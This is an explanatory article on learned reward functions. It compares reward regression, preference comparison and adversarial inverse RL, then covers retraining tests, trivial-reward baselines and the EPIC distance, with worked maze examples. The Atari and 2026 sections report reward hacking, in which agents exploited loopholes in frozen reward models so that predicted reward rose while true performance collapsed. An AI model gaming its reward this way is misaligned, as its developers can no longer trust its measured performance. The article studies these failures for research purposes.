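# Rewards learned by regression, preference comparison and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: what direct comparisons show

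## Three ways to learn a reward function

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent receives a reward, which is a number, after every step, and the reward function is the rule that sets it. A programmer can write this rule in a line or two for a board game, but not for most practical tasks. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that even inserting a peg into a hole using only camera images requires a non-trivial reward function, which engineers usually have to learn from data.

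Learning a reward function means fitting a model, in practice a neural network, to evidence about what the task demands. Reward regression uses numerical scores, preference comparison uses judgments about which of two stretches of behaviour is better, and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) uses expert demonstrations. All three methods produce a function that assigns a number to each step of behaviour, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can then train an agent on that function. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes preference learning as a way to infer the same hidden reward as inverse reinforcement learning, but from preferences instead of a demonstrated policy.

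All three methods output a reward function, so they can be compared. Because people cannot always supply every kind of evidence, it is useful to know how good a reward each kind yields. Someone who recognises a good backflip may be unable to demonstrate one by steering a many-jointed robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that it is much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores.

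### A maze with four squares

All the definitions use one small maze. The agent starts at A. B is east of A, the goal G is east of B, and C is a dead end south of B.

```
A  B  G
   C
```

The *state* is the square where the agent stands. An *action* is a move north, south, east or west, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. A *transition* is the triple (s, a, s′) of a state, an action and the next state, such as (B, east, G), or B→G for short. The *ground-truth reward* is the reward function the experimenter wrote. Here it gives 1 for a move into G and 0 for every other move. The episode ends when the agent reaches G.

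A *policy* π(a|s) is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. To compare policies one adds up rewards over time, with less weight on later ones. The *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weights, and the *return* of a path is

Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

With γ = 0.9, the direct path A→B→G has return 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The path that enters the dead end C first, A→B→C→B→G, reaches the goal two steps later and has return 0.9³ = 0.729. An *optimal policy* has the highest expected return, and in this maze it takes the direct path. The *regret* of a policy is how far its expected return falls below that of the optimal policy, so a policy that always takes the longer path has regret 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171. Experimenters compute regret with the ground-truth reward even when the policy was trained on a learned reward.

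### Reward regression

Regression is the plainest of the three procedures. The experimenter collects a batch of transitions and obtains a numerical label r for each. The model r̂ predicts a number for every transition in the batch, and gradient descent adjusts the model to reduce the mean squared error

L = (1/N) Σ (r̂(s, a, s′) − r)².

Suppose the model predicts 0.7 for B→G and 0.2 for B→C. The labels are 1 and 0, so the squared errors are 0.09 and 0.04, and the loss is their mean, 0.065. Because the errors are squared, an error of 10 adds a hundred times as much to the loss as an error of 1, and in a task with a wide range of rewards, the largest rewards dominate the fit.

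This procedure does not require training a policy, since an agent that moves at random can generate the transitions. Gleave and colleagues draw a fresh sample for every batch from a fixed distribution of transitions and label it with the ground-truth reward.

They modelled this method on an earlier variant that Christiano and colleagues called "target", but the two differ in important ways. In the earlier variant, the label is the total reward of a segment, a short run of consecutive steps, and the model can match that total without dividing it correctly among the steps. For example, the segment A→B→G has total 1, and a model can match it with the correct rewards, 0 and 1, or with 0.5 and 0.5. Only other segments can settle the division, such as two bumps against the wall at A (total 0) and a bump followed by the move to B (also 0). Christiano and colleagues also ran the regression inside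 a loop that trained a policy on the reward model as it developed. Whether reward regression has a *co-trained policy*, a policy trained while the reward is being learned, therefore depends on the experimenter's set-up.

### Preference comparison

Here the evidence is a set of pairs of segments, σ¹ and σ², each with a verdict on which is better. The model never sees a number to imitate. It still assigns a reward to each transition, and a formula due to Bradley and Terry turns these rewards into the probability that a judge prefers σ¹:

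P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = exp(Σ₁ r̂) / (exp(Σ₁ r̂) + exp(Σ₂ r̂)),

where Σ₁ r̂ is the sum of predicted rewards along σ¹ and Σ₂ r̂ the sum along σ². Only the difference between the sums counts. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to the Elo system in chess, in which the gap between two ratings gives the probability that one player beats the other. Their sums carry no discount, which amounts to assuming that the judge does not care when in the clip the good or bad thing happens.

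For a worked case, let σ¹ be A→B→G and σ² be A→B→C, and let the model predict 0.1 for A→B, 0.7 for B→G and 0.2 for B→C. The sums are 0.8 and 0.3, and the probability is

P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = e^0.8 / (e^0.8 + e^0.3) = 2.226 / 3.575 ≈ 0.62.

Training minimises the cross-entropy between such probabilities and the verdicts:

L = −Σ [μ(1) log P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) + μ(2) log P(σ² ≻ σ¹)].

The pair μ records the judge's choice as (1, 0) for σ¹, (0, 1) for σ² and (½, ½) for a tie. Christiano and colleagues discard comparisons that the judge declares impossible to make. If the judge chose the path to the goal, this comparison adds −log 0.62 ≈ 0.47 to the loss, whereas the opposite choice would have added 0.97. Human judges also make mistakes at a steady rate, even on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assume a 10 per cent chance that the answer is random. This changes the predicted probability from 0.62 to 0.9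 × 0.62 + 0.05 ≈ 0.61 and caps all predictions at 0.95, which limits how much one careless answer can distort the fit.

Adding 3 to every predicted reward adds 6 to both sums in the example and changes no probability, so comparisons between segments of equal length cannot determine the zero point of the reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalise the predictions to zero mean and a constant standard deviation before training a policy on them. The scale of the reward can also drift. If every judge always chooses the path to the goal, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two sums widens, and the formula sets no limit on that gap. A penalty on large outputs prevents this drift, and Gleave and colleagues remark that the weight of their penalty mostly controls the scale of the finished reward.

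Preference comparison usually trains a policy along with the reward model. In the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, three processes run concurrently: a policy acts in the environment and trains on the current predicted reward, pairs of segments from its behaviour are selected and sent to the judge, and the reward model trains on all verdicts so far. *On the Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) divides the same work into a repeating cycle of collecting trajectories, eliciting preferences, fitting the reward and improving the policy. In both versions, what gets judged depends on how the policy behaves, so the reward model learns little about states the policy no longer visits.

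*Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons*, a tutorial for the open-source software library imitation, implements the cycle for a simulated pendulum. The program starts with 20 pairs of 100-step fragments, fits the reward model to the preferences between them, trains the agent for a thousand steps, and repeats until it has 200 comparisons. It then adds a step that is not part of the cycle, freezing the reward and training a new agent on that reward alone. The new agent has a *retrained policy*, one that starts from random initial values after the reward has stopped changing. McKinney and colleagues call the co-trained policy the "sampler" and the retrained one the "relearner".

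Preference comparison does not require this cycle. Gleave and colleagues run it without a co-trained policy, sampling new five-step segments for every batch.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour, using demonstrations that contain no scores or preference judgments. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) makes the standard assumption that the expert maximises the sum of its reward and a bonus for keeping its actions varied. Such an expert takes good actions more often than bad ones, but has some chance of taking any action.

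Under this assumption, one can look for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. The gradient of that probability has one part that raises the reward of what the expert did and another that lowers the reward of what an agent optimal for the current reward estimate would do. Estimating the second part requires samples of that agent's behaviour, and the only practical way to get them is to train such an agent. AIRL therefore needs a policy trained alongside the reward, unlike the other two methods.

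The method casts the problem as a contest between a classifier and a policy. The classifier D receives a transition and outputs the probability that it came from the demonstrations and not from the policy:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s)), with

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The term π(a|s) is simply the policy's own probability of the action, a known number, so the classifier can improve only by changing g and h, which are neural networks. After the demonstrations are in hand, training repeats four steps:

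1. Run the current policy and record its transitions.
2. Train g and h by logistic regression, with the demonstrations as one class and the policy's transitions as the other. The loss is −E[log D] over the demonstrations, minus E[log(1 − D)] over the policy's transitions.
3. Compute a reward for the policy, log D − log(1 − D). Substituting the formula for D reduces it to f − log π(a|s).
4. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

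Early in training, the move east from B might have g(B, east) = 0.4, with h(B) = 0.9 and h(G) = 0. Then f = 0.4 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.5 and exp f ≈ 0.61. A policy that still picks its moves at random takes this one with probability 0.25, so D = 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71, and the classifier classifies the move as the expert's. The policy's reward is −0.5 − log 0.25 ≈ 0.89, so the policy learns to go east more often. When its probability of going east reaches 0.61, D falls to one half. If the expert goes east more often than that, the next round of classifier training raises f.

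AIRL training ends when the policy acts as the expert does. D is then one half everywhere, and f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, so f retains information about the reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning, an older method, also trains a policy against a classifier, but its classifier lacks this structure. At the end of training, the classifier outputs one half for every state and action, so no reward can be extracted from it.

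After training, the experimenter keeps only g, since h and the policy are no longer needed. A *state-action* reward model takes both the state and the action as input, as in the example. A *state-only* model, g(s), takes only the state, so in this maze it would have to give the moves east and south from B the same value. Fu and colleagues impose this restriction deliberately where they want the reward to transfer to a changed environment. AIRL needs demonstrations and an environment in which to run its policy. It receives no labelled examples of bad behaviour and uses the policy's own attempts instead.

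### Why a learned reward need not be the true one

Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each square, with Φ(G) = 0 because the episode ends there. *Potential shaping* replaces the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Let Φ(A) = 0.9, Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(C) = 0.9, which are the best returns available from those squares. The reward for B→G drops from 1 to 0. A→B and C→B stay at 0, and B→C falls to 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. The direct path now has return 0 and the detour −0.171, the same difference as before, even though the new reward gives nothing for reaching the goal and penalizes entering the dead end. Along any path the added terms cancel in pairs, because each square's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. Only −Φ(A) remains, and it is the same for every path from A to G, so the choice of policy cannot affect it.

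*Positive scaling*, which multiplies the reward by a constant greater than zero, also leaves the optimal policies alone. Gleave and colleagues call two rewards *equivalent* if positive scaling and potential shaping turn one into the other:

R_B(s, a, s′) = λR_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with λ > 0.

Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies for any starting state and any transition dynamics. A measure of the distance between a learned reward and the true one should therefore be zero when the two are equivalent, and the EPIC distance has this property by construction.

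Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping if episodes never end, but it can do harm in the maze, where they do end. If every move earns an extra 1, the direct path has return 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, but an agent that bumps into a wall forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the optimal policy avoids the goal. As noted above, comparisons of equal-length segments cannot determine this constant. The zero point of a preference-based reward is therefore harmless in tasks of fixed length but can do harm when episode length varies. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their tasks, though their reason was that the timing of an episode's end gives away information about the task.

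The shaped reward in the example, which is 0 for the best move and negative for a worse one, is called the advantage function in reinforcement learning. Shaping matters to AIRL in particular because f converges to the advantage function of its variety-loving expert. Fu and colleagues included the part γh(s′) − h(s), which has the form of a shaping term, to absorb the shaping and keep it out of g.

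How much of the reward function remains undetermined depends on the kind of data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove what each kind leaves undetermined even with unlimited data. The table gives their main cases, with a first row that follows directly from the definition of a label.

| Evidence, in unlimited supply | What it leaves open |
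|---|---|
| A reward label on every possible transition | Only the reward of impossible transitions |
| The return of every episode from a start state | Shaping with Φ = 0 at the start states; transitions the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Only the reward of impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with the same Φ at all start states; transitions the agent can never reach |
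| Demonstrations by an expert who varies its actions | Any potential shaping; shifts of reward between chance outcomes; transitions the agent can never reach |
| Demonstrations by an optimal expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the expert visits |

Demonstrations constrain the reward less than labels do because they record choices, which depend only on how the total rewards of whole futures compare. An optimal expert in the maze always walks A→B→G. This behavior fits the ground-truth reward, but it fits equally well a reward that adds −5 for entering C. It also fits one that adds 0.1 for entering C, since the detour from B through C is then worth 0.1 + 0.81 = 0.91, compared with 1 for going straight to the goal. The two routes become equally good when the added reward reaches 0.19. A single label on the transition B→C rules out all of these alternatives.

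An expert that varies its actions reveals more about the reward. It occasionally moves into C, and the rarity of that move measures how bad it is. But its behavior can never reveal how a reward is divided between outcomes it does not control. Suppose the floor at A is slippery, so that a move east reaches B with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent at A. A reward of 1 for reaching B and −4 for slipping averages to 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, the same as giving no reward for either outcome. An expert acts on average reward, so it behaves identically in both cases, while a label on a single slip shows −4. This ambiguity disappears if the reward model does not take the next state as input, but the ambiguity from shaping remains in whatever form such a model can express.

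Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the only aim is an optimal policy for the environment where the data came from. The exception is noiseless comparisons, which give the order of rewards but not their sizes. Sizes matter when outcomes depend on chance. With rewards of 0, 1 and 3, a coin toss between 0 and 3 is better than a certain 1, but with rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5, which have the same order, a coin toss between 0 and 1.5 is worse. Noise helps because it has a known form. If a judge prefers one segment 73 times in a hundred, the learner can infer how large the difference is. If the judge always prefers it, the learner can infer only which segment is better. Skalse and colleagues assume that the learner has the right model of the judge or the expert, including the amount of noise. Real people will seldom fit such a model exactly, and real data sets are finite.

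### The synthetic oracle

An experimenter can measure how close a learned reward is to the true reward only if the true reward is known. Most comparisons therefore replace the person with a *synthetic oracle*, a program that produces the labels, preferences or demonstrations from the ground-truth reward. The reward model has access only to the oracle's output, and the experimenter later scores the result against the ground truth. An oracle is also cheap and does not tire, so it can supply far more data than a group of paid judges would.

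For regression, the oracle returns the true reward of each transition. For preferences, researchers have used different oracles. The oracle of Christiano and colleagues always picks the segment with the higher total and declares a tie when the totals are equal. The one that McKinney and colleagues use picks at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula with the ground-truth reward in place of r̂. Given A→B→G and A→B→C, whose true totals are 1 and 0, it picks the path to the goal with probability e / (e + 1) ≈ 0.73. By the argument above, these random choices are less reliable but more informative in the long run.

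Demonstrations take more work to produce, because they require a trained policy as well as a reward function. Fu and colleagues first train an expert policy on the ground-truth reward by ordinary reinforcement learning, then record its behaviour for AIRL, which has no access to that reward. Gleave and colleagues do the same with nine training runs that differ only in their random seed, and they take the demonstrations from the run with the highest ground-truth return. The demonstrations can therefore reflect faults in the reinforcement learning algorithm that trained the expert. If training had settled on a policy that always looks into C first, the demonstrations would include that detour, and AIRL would search for a reward that makes it worthwhile.

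## Judging a reward by training a new policy on it

The usual way to judge a learned reward is to train an agent on it and see how well the agent does the task. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method, a rollout being a recorded run of a policy. In the strict version, the experimenter freezes the learned reward, trains a new policy from scratch on it alone, and measures that policy's ground-truth return. To interpret this return, the experimenter needs to compare it with the returns of a policy trained on the ground-truth reward and a policy that acts at random. For example, if the policy trained on the ground-truth reward gets 1,000, a return of 900 is good when the random policy gets 0 but poor when it gets 880.

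### The return of the co-trained policy

McKinney and colleagues observe that earlier work on reward learning has mainly skipped these steps and reported the ground-truth return of the co-trained policy. That return can differ widely from a retrained policy's, because the co-trained policy trains on a series of reward models, each of which has to be right only about the policy's behaviour at the time. If the policy drifts towards an overrated state, that state appears in the next batch of comparisons and the judge's verdicts lower its reward. A retrained policy has to learn everything from the last reward model, without these corrections, and it starts with clumsy behaviour that the co-trained policy gave up long ago.

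In the maze, a small error in the reward model can make the optimal policy for the frozen reward much worse than the co-trained policy. Suppose the co-trained policy walks A→B→G and has stopped visiting the dead end C. The final reward model is correct everywhere except that it gives 0.12 for bumping into the wall at C. Under this reward, the direct path still has a return of 0.9, but an agent that enters C and bumps into the wall forever collects 0.9² × 0.12 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.972. The optimal policy for the frozen reward therefore does this and gets a ground-truth return of 0, while the co-trained policy gets 0.9.

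McKinney and colleagues concede that someone who needs only a passable policy for the training environment can keep the co-trained policy and discard the reward. In their view, such a method has not learned a reward function and is at most a way of learning policies from preferences. A true reward function would let a practitioner later train a different kind of agent or use a stronger algorithm. Retraining is also the only way to get a comparable return from all three methods, because reward regression on a fixed batch of transitions has no co-trained policy.

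### False negatives and false positives

The test wrongly rejects a good reward when reinforcement learning fails to optimise it. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that this happens. It studied rewards learned by a descendant of generative adversarial imitation learning from 100 expert trajectories for each of several simulated walking robots. New policies trained on the final rewards performed poorly even in the expert's own environment, as has also happened with some AIRL rewards. The four-legged Ant ended with a negative return, and the other robots stopped improving well short of the expert's performance.

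The rewards were part of the problem. Sapora and colleagues improved them by averaging five classifiers, training the classifiers on all past behaviour of the co-trained policies, and occasionally resetting those policies to random values. They then added a potential shaping term, chosen by an evolutionary search over 300 generations of 64 candidates, each scored by how fast a new policy learned with it. Retraining improved markedly on every robot. A shaping term taken from the expert's own value estimates helped on Ant but hindered learning on the other three robots. All these rewards have the same optimal policies, so the differences in return must come from the training.

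An experimenter can often recognise a false negative by also computing the retrained policy's return under the *learned* reward. If a known policy, such as the expert or the co-trained policy, earns more learned reward than the retrained one, then training failed to maximise the learned reward. In the maze example, the retrained policy earns more learned reward than the co-trained policy (0.972 against 0.9) but has a lower ground-truth return, so the reward is at fault.

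False positives are harder to detect. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C (not the squares of the maze). The user likes A best, then B, then C, so suppose the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The learned rewards are 2, 0 and 1. A policy trained on the learned rewards goes to A and has no regret, because A still has the highest reward. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. Retraining in the original environment cannot reveal this error, so some experimenters also retrain in changed environments.

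### Frozen rewards in Atari

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) briefly reports an early retraining test with deep networks. The researchers used demonstrations to start training the policy, and trained the reward model on up to 6,800 comparisons of clips less than two seconds long while the policy played. In most of these experiments, a synthetic oracle compared the clips using the game score. For each of nine games, the researchers then froze the reward model from their best run and trained a new agent on it.

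The new agents did not do significantly better than the co-trained ones in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though a finished reward model might be expected to make learning easier than a half-formed one. The learning curves for these three games rule out a false negative, because the predicted reward rose during training while the game score fell sharply. The agents had therefore found loopholes in the reward and were exploiting them, which researchers call reward hacking.

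Montezuma's Revenge is the most instructive of the three. Ibarz and colleagues also plotted learned reward against true reward, with the policy and reward model fixed after a successful run, and in this game the reward learned from synthetic preferences agreed well with the score. A reward can therefore look accurate on the behaviour of the policy trained alongside it and still mislead a new policy.

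They concluded that people should keep giving feedback while the agent trains, since a judge can mark down an exploit as soon as it appears. They found persistent reward hacking only when the reward was frozen, which they presented as a departure from their method. Their advice is sound for training a good Atari player, but it implies that the reward model alone did not describe the task in those three games.

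### More training for the policy, a worse reward

McKinney and colleagues made this side experiment the main subject of a paper. They tested only preference comparison, with a synthetic oracle, and asked what makes retraining fail. Their first task was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that is rewarded for running forward and penalized slightly for effort. Every run of reward learning used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments, spread over 50 rounds. The researchers varied only the co-trained policy's total training steps, from 1 million to 8 million. The policy therefore trained for about 20,000 steps between batches of comparisons in the shortest runs and about 160,000 in the longest.

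For each reward-learning budget, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each, using the same algorithm and settings as for the co-trained policies. As the budget grew, the co-trained policies earned a higher ground-truth return but the retrained policies earned a lower one, so choosing a budget by co-trained return would have selected the worst rewards.

They attribute this to the coverage of the data. A policy that trains for longer between batches soon runs well, so almost all the segments the judge sees show good running. In an example data set from an 8-million-step run, the segments cluster at high ground-truth reward, whereas in one from a 1-million-step run they spread over the whole range. A reward model trained on the first set learns to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but it gets little data on how a robot goes from flailing to running,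 which a new policy must learn first.

This explanation is plausible, but McKinney and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis, and their experiment does not isolate it. A direct test would keep the long training budget and add comparisons of bad behaviour. Their HalfCheetah results also do not separate the two kinds of failure described above. The reward could guide a new policy poorly because it favours the wrong behaviour, or because it favours the right behaviour but does not increase as the policy makes early progress towards it. The published curves show ground-truth return, which is low in either case.

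### Two rooms and five reward models

Their second task removes this ambiguity. A wall with a two-square gap divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inside and an outside room. The ground-truth reward ranges from −1 to 10 and favours staying inside. The grid is small enough that the researchers could calculate the best policy for each learned reward instead of training one (strictly, the best policy for an agent that keeps its actions slightly varied). Any low return must therefore come from the learned reward.

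They compared a single reward network with an ensemble of five, over 20 random seeds. Each network in the ensemble learned from its own random resampling of the comparisons, and the reward was the average of their normalised outputs. The ensemble made almost no difference to the co-trained policies but had a large effect on the retrained ones. With a single network, some retrained policies did much better than their co-trained counterparts, and almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero. Every policy retrained with the ensemble's reward did at least as well as its co-trained counterpart.

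The co-trained policies spend most of their time inside, so the comparisons contain little information about the outside room, and a neural network can output almost anything there. If it gives one outside square a higher reward than any inside square, the optimal policy goes to that square and stays. Averaging five networks makes this less likely. If their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 10/√5 ≈ 4.5. The errors in a real ensemble are not fully independent, because all five networks learn from samples of the same comparisons, but a false peak in one network seldom coincides with a peak in the other four.

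The HalfCheetah result did not extend to a third task, a 10-by-10 grid with reward in one corner. Training the co-trained policy for longer did not harm the retrained ones there, although the learned reward did move further from the true reward by the EPIC distance after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small grid the co-trained policy either finds the optimum in every round or fails to explore at all, so there is no gradual decline. They also caution that all their tasks have simple ground-truth rewards (the one for HalfCheetah is essentially linear in the model's inputs), that the failures in Atari may have a different cause, and that ensembles and shorter training may not help in larger systems.

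### Retraining tests in 2025 and 2026

Later work has applied the test to rewards that do not come from preferences alone. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use preference comparison to learn a correction to a faulty reward written by a person. They cite McKinney and colleagues as the reason for their retraining test, in which new policies have different random seeds and train for longer than the policies used during learning. In simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring, the new policies came close to the optimum. With the pandemic reward, longer training improved them.

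Glucose monitoring was the exception. Performance there declined when training ran substantially longer than it had during reward learning. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as the old one. This is practical, but it makes the result depend on the number of training steps. A reward that works for a fixed number of steps and fails beyond it has an error that longer training will expose. The results also come from only three seeds, and the handwritten part of the reward may have supplied sensible values where the preference data gave none.

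Using few seeds is a particular weakness here because failures can be rare and severe. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a baseline in which the reward model is frozen after an early phase while the policy keeps learning. In one seed, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model, and its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed. The effect on the average across seeds was small and not statistically significant. Such a collapse could be missed if only averages are reported, and may never occur in an experiment with only three seeds.

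The policies in that baseline continue from their earlier training, so they are not strictly retrained. *CriticHack* (2026) also starts from a policy that already has some skill, then optimises robot policies against rewards computed from images. Policies that start this way skip the clumsy early phase where, according to the coverage hypothesis, learned rewards are weakest. In a drawer task, when the study multiplied one learned reward by the output of a frozen model that recognises success, success rose by 15.5 percentage points, but the robot handled the wrong object about as often as before. The success model's training data included labelled attempts by policies optimised against learned rewards, so it covered some of the behaviour that exploits a reward.

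### Rewards that contain no information

A high return after retraining is evidence for a reward only if a worthless reward would have led to a lower return. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, checked this for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions without acting in the environment. In the tasks of D4RL, a standard collection of such data sets, they replaced every reward with zero or with the data set's average reward, trained policies as usual, and scored them by the true reward. The table gives some of their results for the advantage-weighted regression algorithm, averaged over three seeds.

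| Task and source of the data | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, partly trained policy | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 | −285.8 |
| Hopper, partly trained policy | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| Hopper, expert | 571.7 | 617.2 | 427.6 | 18.3 |
| Medium-sized maze, trips to random goals | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| Merging traffic, random driving | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 |

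On HalfCheetah, training with a reward of zero yields about 95 per cent of the return from training with the true reward. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, a constant reward does slightly better than the true one. The reward makes a large difference only in the last two tasks.

The algorithm's formula explains the result. Advantage-weighted regression looks for the policy that maximises the average of

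log π(a|s) · exp((R − V(s)) / β)

over the recorded state-action pairs, where R is the return that followed the action, V(s) is the estimated return from that state and β is a constant. The exponential is a weight, which makes the policy copy actions with good outcomes more than actions with bad ones. If every reward is zero, then R and V are zero and every weight is exp 0 = 1. The policy copies all the recorded actions equally, so it does about as well as whoever produced the data. Other offline algorithms also keep the policy close to the recorded actions, with a similar effect.

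Shin and colleagues point out that even a constant reward can teach a policy something when episodes differ in length. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, so a reward of 1 per step favors actions that keep it upright. Shin and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a constant reward of +1 or −1 was often enough to imitate trained policies on standard benchmarks, so the problem also occurs outside offline learning.

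To find tasks where the reward matters, they compute how much return is lost without it. They take the return with the true reward, subtract the best return among three uninformed alternatives (constant reward, zero reward and a random policy), and divide by the difference between the true-reward return and the worst of the three. The result is (134.6 − 44.8) / (134.6 − 30.5) ≈ 86 per cent for the maze, and 2.5 per cent for HalfCheetah with data from a partly trained policy. They set the threshold at 20 per cent, which leaves five of the 17 tasks.

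The baseline changes how one reads their results for preference comparison. They rescale returns so that the true reward scores 100 and a random policy scores 0. On Hopper with data from a partly trained policy, their best learned reward scores 93.6, but a constant reward scores 103.6, so the result is no evidence that the model learned anything from the comparisons. In the medium-sized maze, the best learned reward scores 86.4 after only 15 comparisons, while zero reward scores −11, so the comparisons must have supplied information that the zero reward lacks.

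A trivial-reward baseline has to use the same algorithm as the test of the learned reward. On a mixture of expert and partly trained Hopper data, advantage-weighted regression scores 623 with the true reward and 616 with a constant one. Batch-constrained Q-learning, another offline algorithm, scores 343 with the true reward and 226 with a constant one. In online training with fixed-length episodes, as in HalfCheetah, a constant reward gives every policy the same return, so a policy can't learn anything from it and a random policy is a sufficient baseline.

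## Measuring the distance between two rewards

An experimenter who knows the ground-truth reward can compare the learned reward with it directly, without retraining a policy. A failed training run then cannot make a good reward look bad, and the comparison can include transitions that no trained policy makes. However, the distance between equivalent rewards must be zero, and the obvious measures do not meet this condition.

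### Squared differences and plain correlation

Suppose a world has two states, x and y, a single action, and γ = 0.5. The reward R is 1 for arriving in y and 0 for arriving in x. Shaping R with Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 2 adds 0.5Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to every transition. On the transitions x→x, x→y, y→x and y→y, R is 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the shaped reward R′ is 0, 2, −2 and 0.

The two rewards are equivalent, but with all four transitions equally likely, the root-mean-square difference between them is √((0 + 1 + 4 + 1)/4) ≈ 1.22. A reward of zero everywhere is only 0.71 away from R, so by this measure a useless reward looks closer to R than an equivalent one. The measure can also make the opposite error. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that two rewards can be arbitrarily close and still rank all policies in opposite orders. For example, scaling R by 0.01 and by −0.01 gives two rewards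 that differ by only 0.014.

Correlation solves the problem of scale, since multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves its correlation with any other reward unchanged. To turn the correlation ρ into a distance, Gleave and colleagues use the *Pearson distance*

D = √(1 − ρ) / √2,

which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 1 for perfectly opposed ones and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. Shaping still gets in the way. R and R′ have covariance 0.5 and standard deviations 0.5 and 1.41, so ρ ≈ 0.71 and D ≈ 0.38 instead of 0.

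### The EPIC distance

EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, removes the shaping before it takes the Pearson distance. The removal, called *canonicalisation*, replaces a reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)].

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and A is an action drawn from another. The term E[R(s, A, S′)] is the average reward for leaving s. Shaping changes this average by −Φ(s) plus a constant that is the same for all states, so subtracting the average cancels the −Φ(s) in the shaped reward. The average for leaving s′ cancels γΦ(s′) in the same way, and the last term centres the result on zero.

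In the example, the average reward for leaving either state under R is 0.5. Under R′, it is 1 for leaving x and −1 for leaving y, and the overall average is 0. The canonicalised value of y→x under R′ is therefore −2 + 0.5 × 1 − (−1) − 0.5 × 0 = −0.5.

| Transition | R | R′ | C(R) | C(R′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x→x | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| x→y | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y→x | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
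| y→y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two columns are identical, so their correlation is 1 and the EPIC distance is 0. Gleave and colleagues prove that the distance is 0 for every pair of equivalent rewards.

In larger environments they estimate the averages from samples. Their standard setting combines each of 32,768 transitions with each of 32,768 state-action pairs, which takes about a billion evaluations of the reward but few steps in the environment. Some combinations are jumps that no agent could make, and a later variant called DARD tries to reduce their number.

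Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the correlation unchanged. This is harmless in the endless, discounted tasks for which Gleave and colleagues prove their results, but episodes in the four-square maze end, and adding 1 to every move there makes it optimal to avoid the goal. The EPIC distance between the original and altered rewards is still 0 if the calculation covers only the moves before the episode ends. To detect the difference, the calculation must also include what happens after the goal, as a state where the agent stays and earns nothing.

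### Path and Cliff

Retraining can miss differences between rewards that EPIC detects. Gleave and colleagues demonstrate this with hand-written rewards for a 3-by-3 grid. Two of them, Path and Cliff, have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds, so an experimenter who trained a policy on each in that grid could wrongly conclude they are equivalent. Their EPIC distance is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85.

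The difference affects behaviour once the floor is slippery. Under Cliff, the short route through the middle row runs beside squares that carry a penalty of 4, while the top row is safe but carries a penalty of 1. Counting only these two penalties, the safer route is better when the chance of falling exceeds one in four. With enough slipping, the optimal policy takes the top row under Cliff but not under Path.

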